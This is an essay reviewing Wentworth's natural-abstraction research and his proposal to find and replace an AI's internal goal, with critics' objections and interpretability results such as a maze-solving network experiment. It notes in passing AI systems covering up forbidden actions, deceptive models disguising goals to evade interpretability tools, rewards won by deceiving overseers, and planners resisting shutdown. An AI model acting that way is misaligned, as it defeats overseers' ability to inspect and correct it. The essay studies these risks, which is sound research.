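In 2021 johnswentworth planned to test each part of the hypothesis. He would simulate a realistic system in detail, check whether the information that reached distant parts fitted into a small summary, and see whether people recognised the summary. To test convergence, he would train a network in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside the network. But the obvious way to calculate the summaries is far too slow. Even writing one down for the patches of wood in a chair would take space that grows exponentially with the number of patches. He planned to start with linear approximations, but these failed because chaotic systems are not close to linear. Much of the later theory began as an attempt to make these experiments possible.

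The 2022 update of *The Plan* mentions two experiments that Wentworth had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth also looked for "local" abstractions in a small image-generating network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reported that this went quite well.

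The failed image editor of 2023 and 2024 was a more ambitious version of the second experiment. Wentworth and Lorell tried to change natural latents inside an existing image generator, hoping that each change would alter something a person would recognise. Wentworth later said that it worked about as well as the MNIST experiment, but he had set a harder goal. He now wanted to move one person's head, where before he had wanted only to move anything in the picture in a natural way, so the earlier success was quite modest. The two also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow, without a notable result.

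Other researchers asked Wentworth why he was working on images when most of the field studied language models. He answered that he cares about patterns in the physical world, and that it is much easier to get to physical objects from pixels than from words. One interpretability researcher found this baffling, because an image is a messy grid of coloured dots seen from one camera angle, while text is already organised into concepts people understand. Wentworth replied that this organising is what he needs to explain. I think he has the stronger argument, at least for testing his own hypothesis, because people have already put human concepts into the data when a network learns from human writing.

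### The objections

The three reviewers who learned about the failed proof published the most thorough critique of this work in March 2023, after showing Wentworth a draft. They thought that the research direction was important but that he had made less progress than he believed. He agreed with a surprising amount of their critique.

Their most basic objection was that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores what it knows. A well-encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but nobody without the key can use it. So two minds might have "the same" concept in Wentworth's sense even if translating between them was impossible in practice. Wentworth fully agreed, and said he had spent the past month on the problem. It is still on his list of bottlenecks in the 2025 version of *The Plan*.

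The reviewers also objected that his definitions depend on how one divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Their positions share information. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those terms the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which is a strong reason to divide the world by place. One reviewer was not persuaded, because the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable to use. The later theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what the two parts are.

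Wentworth has a much better answer to the complaint that his theorems held only at infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy, so a theory that covers only what survives at infinite distances will miss most useful concepts. Wentworth conceded this in 2023 and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. Natural latents largely fix the problem, since they work for finite systems and quantify the error.

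Wentworth had also said it was basically proven that the world has small summaries at large distances. The reviewers pointed out that his theorems did not address the size of the summaries, and he admitted that he had been overexcited. He conceded less about the shortage of experiments, saying that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than build a defensible proof, and that he ran experiments when he expected to learn something from them.

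The MIRI researcher who gave the molecule 57 example reached a harsher verdict after questioning Wentworth during a journey of about 36 hours. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought the technical results were oversold. One theorem required infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. Another showed that probabilities take a convenient form whenever a small summary of the data exists, but he wanted to understand why such summaries exist. Wentworth called this "a great big gap" and thanked him for finding it. Natural latents address the first problem but leave much of the second, because the theorem shows what follows if a natural latent exists but reveals much less about when one will exist.

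The same researcher guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a huge number of other things. A mind's design, training and goals would then determine which of them it pays attention to. This seems to me the most serious objection to the programme, because Yudkowsky could still be right about the AI even if Wentworth is right about the structure of the world.

Some commenters on the 2025 update made a related criticism, that Wentworth and Lorell generalise from toy cases. One compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This reader thought natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and the general concept of a tree. Another compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many separate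 ideas go into both.

Wentworth asks why almost every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines. A third reader answered that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once, so they only draw diagrams they can follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need too many arrows to follow. If this is right, some of the simplicity Wentworth finds in the world comes from the people describing it, and an AI with a larger working memory might use concepts that no human could hold in mind.

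### Whether networks converge

The theorem can't be used to predict which concepts a trained network will use, so researchers have to examine networks to find out. Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence already favours convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Researchers find many interpretable features inside neural networks, and they can often merge parts of different networks successfully. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks are converging on a common representation of reality.

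Other results are less encouraging. Image classifiers often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but some features appear in one network and not in another. Copies of the language model BERT from separate training runs handled new tasks differently. In 2023, researchers trained small networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that they learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and the same sequence of data. Success at a task therefore does not by itself guarantee that a network has learned one particular set of concepts.

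Most of the favourable evidence also comes from networks that people trained on human text and photographs. These networks could resemble one another, and us, because we chose their training data. The resemblance would still be useful to Wentworth if AGI learns from similar data, but it would be weak evidence about minds in general. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because, as one reader complained, it is about "most" cognitive systems, so its defenders can dismiss any pair that fails to share a concept as an exception.

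Wentworth admits he understands this side of the problem less well. The 2025 version of *The Plan* separates a "territory-first" approach, which studies physical systems, from a "mind-first" approach, which looks for laws governing how patterns in the data end up inside a network. Natural latents belong to the territory-first approach. For the mind-first approach, he suggests singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a model's structure affects what it learns. One commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while real training moves by small local steps. If a solution has a thousand pieces that are useless until all of them are in place, local training will practically never find it, so what a network learns depends on the path training takes as well as on the world.

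An essay from February 2026 disputes even the example of the gas. It argues that physicists can't derive thermodynamics from the motion of molecules without choosing which microscopic states to group together and making an extra assumption about the early universe. Different observers might choose differently, so the essay denies that convergence between AIs would make alignment more tractable. This seems too strong for the gas, because anyone who wants to predict the pressure on the walls of a box, and can't follow every molecule, has very little choice about what to measure. But they have far more choice about what counts as a window, and Wentworth's programme needs an AI to share concepts that are much less like energy than the concept of a window is.

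## Retargeting the search: could an AI's goal be found and replaced?

An AI could share all our concepts and still have learned a terrible goal. The last step of Wentworth's programme is meant to deal with this. He described it in August 2022, four months before the update, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Many alignment proposals at the time consisted of a complicated training scheme plus a remark that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that with tools that good, researchers could skip the scheme and do three things:

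1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen alignment target, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire the search so that its goal is the concept from step 1.

Retargeting is attractive because its crucial step uses no reward signal. Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, which is choosing the right goal, and an inner problem, which is making sure the AI ends up with it. In items 16 to 19 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that training by reward doesn't solve the inner problem. Evolution selected humans very strictly for leaving descendants, yet humans don't explicitly pursue that goal and they invented contraception. Training acts on an AI's behaviour, and nobody knows a systematic way to put a particular property into the system that produces the behaviour. Reward is also a poor guide because an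 AI can earn it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. If researchers could write the goal in directly, it would hardly matter which goal training had produced. Wentworth says his method "completely and totally eliminates" the inner problem.

Wentworth calls the method a baseline and doesn't think it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". He also expects researchers to have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, because they could otherwise end up with a misaligned AI before they retarget it.

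Wentworth names two assumptions, natural abstractions and a retargetable search. Spelled out, the procedure needs all of the following to be true:

- The AI contains a general-purpose search.
- The search takes its goal from somewhere people can replace it.
- Interpretability tools can find the search, the goal and the target concept.
- The AI's concepts include a target that is safe to aim at.
- The new goal survives while the AI goes on learning.

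Wentworth says that if his assumptions fail, the complicated schemes will probably run into problems too, and the AI might not be very dangerous anyway. But the second point holds only if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, which his critics doubt.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah raised the main objection in the comments on Wentworth's post. He thinks a trained AI probably won't work by retargetable search, because search is slow compared with rules of thumb and training favours whatever is efficient. An AI limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever proposed them, and replacing the goal used to choose among them may change little.

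Wentworth answered that a good search doesn't have to try everything. In a maze, for example, one can begin by ignoring the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide to which way to turn. The same method works for any start and exit, so a search can be efficient without being tied to one goal.

Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different kinds of AI. Shah pictured an AI that is one large search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth pictured an AI that repeatedly calls a general search routine on smaller subproblems. He wants to replace the goal only in the "outermost call" and leave the AI free to set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a trained AI could plausibly work this way, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expects real systems to be more closely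 tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

Yudkowsky gives Wentworth some support on this point. In item 22 he says that general intelligence works because of a relatively simple core structure, rather than a collection of special-purpose solutions, though he adds that alignment has no such core. Another commenter noted that the procedure also suits an AI whose programmers build in a general search themselves, since it then doesn't depend on training to produce one.

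Retargeting might make an AI less capable. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, combines search with a great deal of specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If somebody gave it a different goal, the search would still run, but that knowledge and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. The commenter who raised this example expected a retargeted AI to lose to competitors that were still pursuing the goals they had trained on. Someone replied that a system so specialised wouldn't be an AGI. The commenter answered that people are general too, and are still much better at seeking status than at constructing large cubes of iron. Another participant accepted that a retargeted AI might be less efficient, but thought it could still do well enough to avert disaster if people retargeted every relevant AI. The method therefore depends on every leading developer using it,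 or on very little competition.

The argument resumed when OpenAI released its o-series models. One participant found it ironic that Shah had called search inefficient, given how excited machine learning researchers now were about using huge amounts of computation to generate ideas and throw most of them away. Shah stood by his view, saying that an AI that does better when it thinks for longer need not contain an explicit goal that someone can overwrite. He agreed that people can redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the program that scores their answers. But if that kept working all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had never been a problem. Shah seems right, because Wentworth's method is for an AI that has a goal of its own underneath its instructions, and an AI's willingness to follow instructions doesn't show where such a goal would be.

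### Finding the right units

Researchers also have to know what the parts of the network represent. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth considers retargeting with an existing technique from the ROME paper. A network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Researchers look for a simple pattern in a table that seems to correspond to a human concept, then change the concept by adding a simple ("low-rank") correction. Wentworth says that such edits aren't all that robust. The patterns turn out to be "polysemantic", meaning that each stands for several things.

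Wentworth concludes that networks look messy because researchers picked the wrong units, while many others conclude that the networks are just messy. Researchers decide that a concept is stored in a single neuron, a direction, or a low-rank pattern because these are easy to measure, and then treat that choice as a discovery. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing something into its basic parts. For example, someone who describes a network as a decision tree will need an enormous tree, and may mistake the complexity of that description for complexity in the network.

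Wentworth himself used to think organisms were hopelessly complex. As a student, he told a professor that nobody should expect to understand them, since they did not evolve to be understandable. He changed his mind largely because of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. Random mutations can easily connect almost any gene regulator to any other, but the networks in real cells don't look random and have a lot of structure that people can interpret. He thinks neural networks surprised people in the same way when Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, began publishing pictures of what individual neurons respond to.

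This is a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't identify the right units. Wentworth hasn't identified them either, since natural latents don't specify how a network stores a concept. He also wants a precise, ideally mathematical, description of the corresponding human concept. If researchers describe an AI's concept in English, they still have to check that the concept matches what a reader takes the English to mean.

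Yudkowsky's objections to interpretability are in items 25 to 27. He says that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a model directs its attention don't help researchers tell whether it was planning to kill us. He argues that even if they could tell that a medium-strength AI was planning this, they would not know from that how to build a stronger one that wasn't. If one company refused to run the system, another would destroy the world two years later. He also says that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

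Retargeting addresses the complaint that knowing about a bad goal doesn't provide a good one, because researchers would use what they find inside the AI to replace its goal. It also avoids training against a detector, at least at first. But Wentworth expects to repeat the edit while training continues. If training still rewards something other than the new goal, it will favour any change that moves the AI's real decision-making away from the place researchers keep overwriting. A commenter on the 2022 post made the related point that a deceptive AI would try to disguise its goals, so the tools would have to detect them before the AI was good enough to fool the tools.

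### What the tools can do now

Item 25 is less true than it was. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate their internal states into readable text, and describes an internal "workspace" holding thoughts that don't appear in a model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The original lens measures how small internal changes affect what comes later and averages this over many positions in a text, but some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. The new version sorts the internal states into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In the developers' tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

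These tools can detect concepts that are active in a model but absent from its output, which would have seemed ambitious in 2022. But they are far from what Wentworth needs. Researchers chose the form of each lens, a single linear map per layer, and they have to discard bad readings afterwards, as one would expect if the units were slightly wrong. A list of words active in a model also doesn't show where its goal is located.

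Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a Claude model that often picked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user had first announced a harmful purpose. They traced much of this to a single internal feature connected with refusal, and turning it down restored most of the right answers. One small edit can therefore undo a specific behaviour in a commercial language model, but nobody has shown that any edit can replace what a model is ultimately trying to achieve.

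The leading laboratories are no longer mainly trying to answer this question. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith (2025), Neel Nanda and six others at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where they could measure progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had spent years trying to break networks down completely into understandable parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

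Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and somebody has to work out why. This approach is sensible, and monitoring models' internals may well prevent disasters. But it leaves fewer people to pursue the complete understanding that retargeting requires.

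### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

The closest thing to a demonstration of retargeting is a small experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to move through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network had apparently learned two goals, and its choice between them was partly predictable. A simple statistical model using three measures of distance predicted the choice correctly in 82.4% of cases, against 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

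About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. The researchers looked at them and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To check, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

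They then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the network would take the direct route to a chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Because these are per-step probabilities, 0.647 gives only about a 1% chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away, though the network could still get there by a less direct route. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network that they hadn't found must also track the cheese.

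Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. For Wentworth's purposes, it matters as much that the goals are redundant and distributed as that they are retargetable. The researchers found part of one goal in a tiny network, in a world where they could see the cheese, and they gained only partial control. It's also doubtful that they changed a goal at all. The channels record where the cheese is, so the edit seems closer to giving the network a false belief about the cheese than to giving it a different goal. A more capable AI would probably notice that the cheese wasn't there.

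### Values spread through a mind

A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update thought that "retarget the search to human values" made no sense because a mind's values are spread messily across the whole of it. On this view, changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. The commenter asked how one would edit a person to pursue a strange goal that is still much simpler than human values: proving the Riemann hypothesis (a mathematical problem then unsolved), printing the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroying all intelligent life, including themselves.

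Making the person enjoy number theory wouldn't be enough, since they would still be very unlikely to carry out the last part. Planting a memory of a solemn promise would set that promise against everything else the person cared about, and they might discover the tampering. The commenter thought that a century of neuroscience might make it possible to get somebody to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, after which their old habits, principles and attachments would take over again. On this view, Wentworth's supporters see that people can obviously work toward a goal for a short time, and wrongly infer that people have a permanent slot for an ultimate goal.

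Another reader replied that people are very good at planning for goals they don't hold. They can ask themselves what they would do if they wanted something quite different, and the resulting plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. An edit that started this process and kept the person from ever stopping would already redirect an impressive amount of ability. Wentworth had said something similar in 2022, when Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human. Wentworth gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He thought that retargeting a human would basically work, although the result would be so single-minded that it would be very unlike a normal person.

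The reply shows that planning ability and goals can be separate for a while, but not that they stay separate over years of learning and reflection. An AGI's edited goal would have to last through any amount of further development. After a few more hours of thought, the original commenter became somewhat more optimistic about keeping a mind on a well-defined research problem, perhaps with repeated edits and at a tenth of its full effort. Developers could then aim an AI at a limited task and use the result to stop others from building AGI. But they would have to hold the AI at a particular level of ability while it worked, and a rapidly improving AI might pass through that level in a few days.

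### What to write in

Suppose the edit works and lasts. Yudkowsky argues in item 24 that neither of the obvious targets, human values and corrigibility, can be reached on a first try. He thinks human values are too complicated to get right, and corrigibility goes against what a capable planner would otherwise do, since an AI that has been shut down can't achieve its goal. He compares it to teaching a system arithmetic and then asking it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Wentworth partly agrees about values. In 2022 he guessed that an AI's concepts were more likely to include what a user intends, or how a human would behave, than human values.

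A reader of the 2025 update gave another reason to avoid using human values as the target. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. The way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how human minds work, so an AI that started with our present values could develop them in a direction we would hate. The reader thought the AI's makers would have to aim it at something indirect, like what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but doubted that an AI would form this concept without being taught it. Somebody replied that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have the right concepts, but its makers would be no better at aiming it at them.

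Even a natural concept may have edges too vague to rely on. A commenter on the 2022 update imagined that our survival depended on whether a palm counts as a tree. Wentworth replied that concepts are clusters of similar things, not definitions with sharp borders, and that minds share a summary of each cluster, such as its centre and spread. The commenter answered that the summary would still vary a little with the training data. A cluster has a very large boundary, the commenter argued, so many of the AI's decisions could go either way, and most of the danger might be at the boundary. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes the same objection to retargeting, that the AI may have concepts for what we care about but very fuzzy ones.

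*The Plan − 2023 Version* has a better answer than the one about clusters. Let V be how good an outcome is and U the score given by the goal written into the AI, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for any outcome. The AI chooses the outcome x with the highest U, while the best outcome is y. Then V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best, which is a small loss if ε is small.

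Disaster comes when U and V agree in ordinary cases but differ elsewhere. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory that made masses of useless tacks when planners judged it by the number of nails, then useless lumps of metal when they judged it by weight. He says the world tends to make a "beeline" for whatever region an approximation fails in, which is the same worry the commenter has about edges. His remedy is to find concepts with exact mathematical forms that hold up under any amount of pressure. Information theory has one. If engineers only make sure that a device's radio leakage is uncorrelated with its secrets, an eavesdropper may still recover them from subtler statistics, but if the leakage shares no information with the secrets, nobody can recover them from it. There is no such formula yet for what a user intends.

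Some people think that training has already solved most of this. The safety researcher Davidad, whose earlier plan involved a formal model of the entire world, now believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". He still thinks that strategic ability and moral ability can diverge in principle. But he says that in practice, the most efficient way to become strategically capable is to learn nearly every human concept and correct its inconsistencies, which makes alignment much easier than he had expected. If he is right, today's models already contain a good target and may already be guided by it, so nobody needs to retarget the search.

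Wentworth gave about a 10% chance to a similar route, in which AIs learn humanlike concepts and ordinary training then more or less works. He expected AIs to learn the concepts. One reader said that Davidad's evidence comes mostly from thousands of hours of conversation with the models, and pointed out that a persuasive but misaligned model would give the same impression. Others doubted that any amount of conversation could show whether the good behaviour would last through a major change in how AIs work.

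In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) is nearly as positive about present models. He calls most of them "pretty well aligned" and finds it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but he is still very worried about future models. Lindsey gives a more specific reason for doubt, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that had fully learned the concept of goodness and acted on it should not need separate teaching for each situation.
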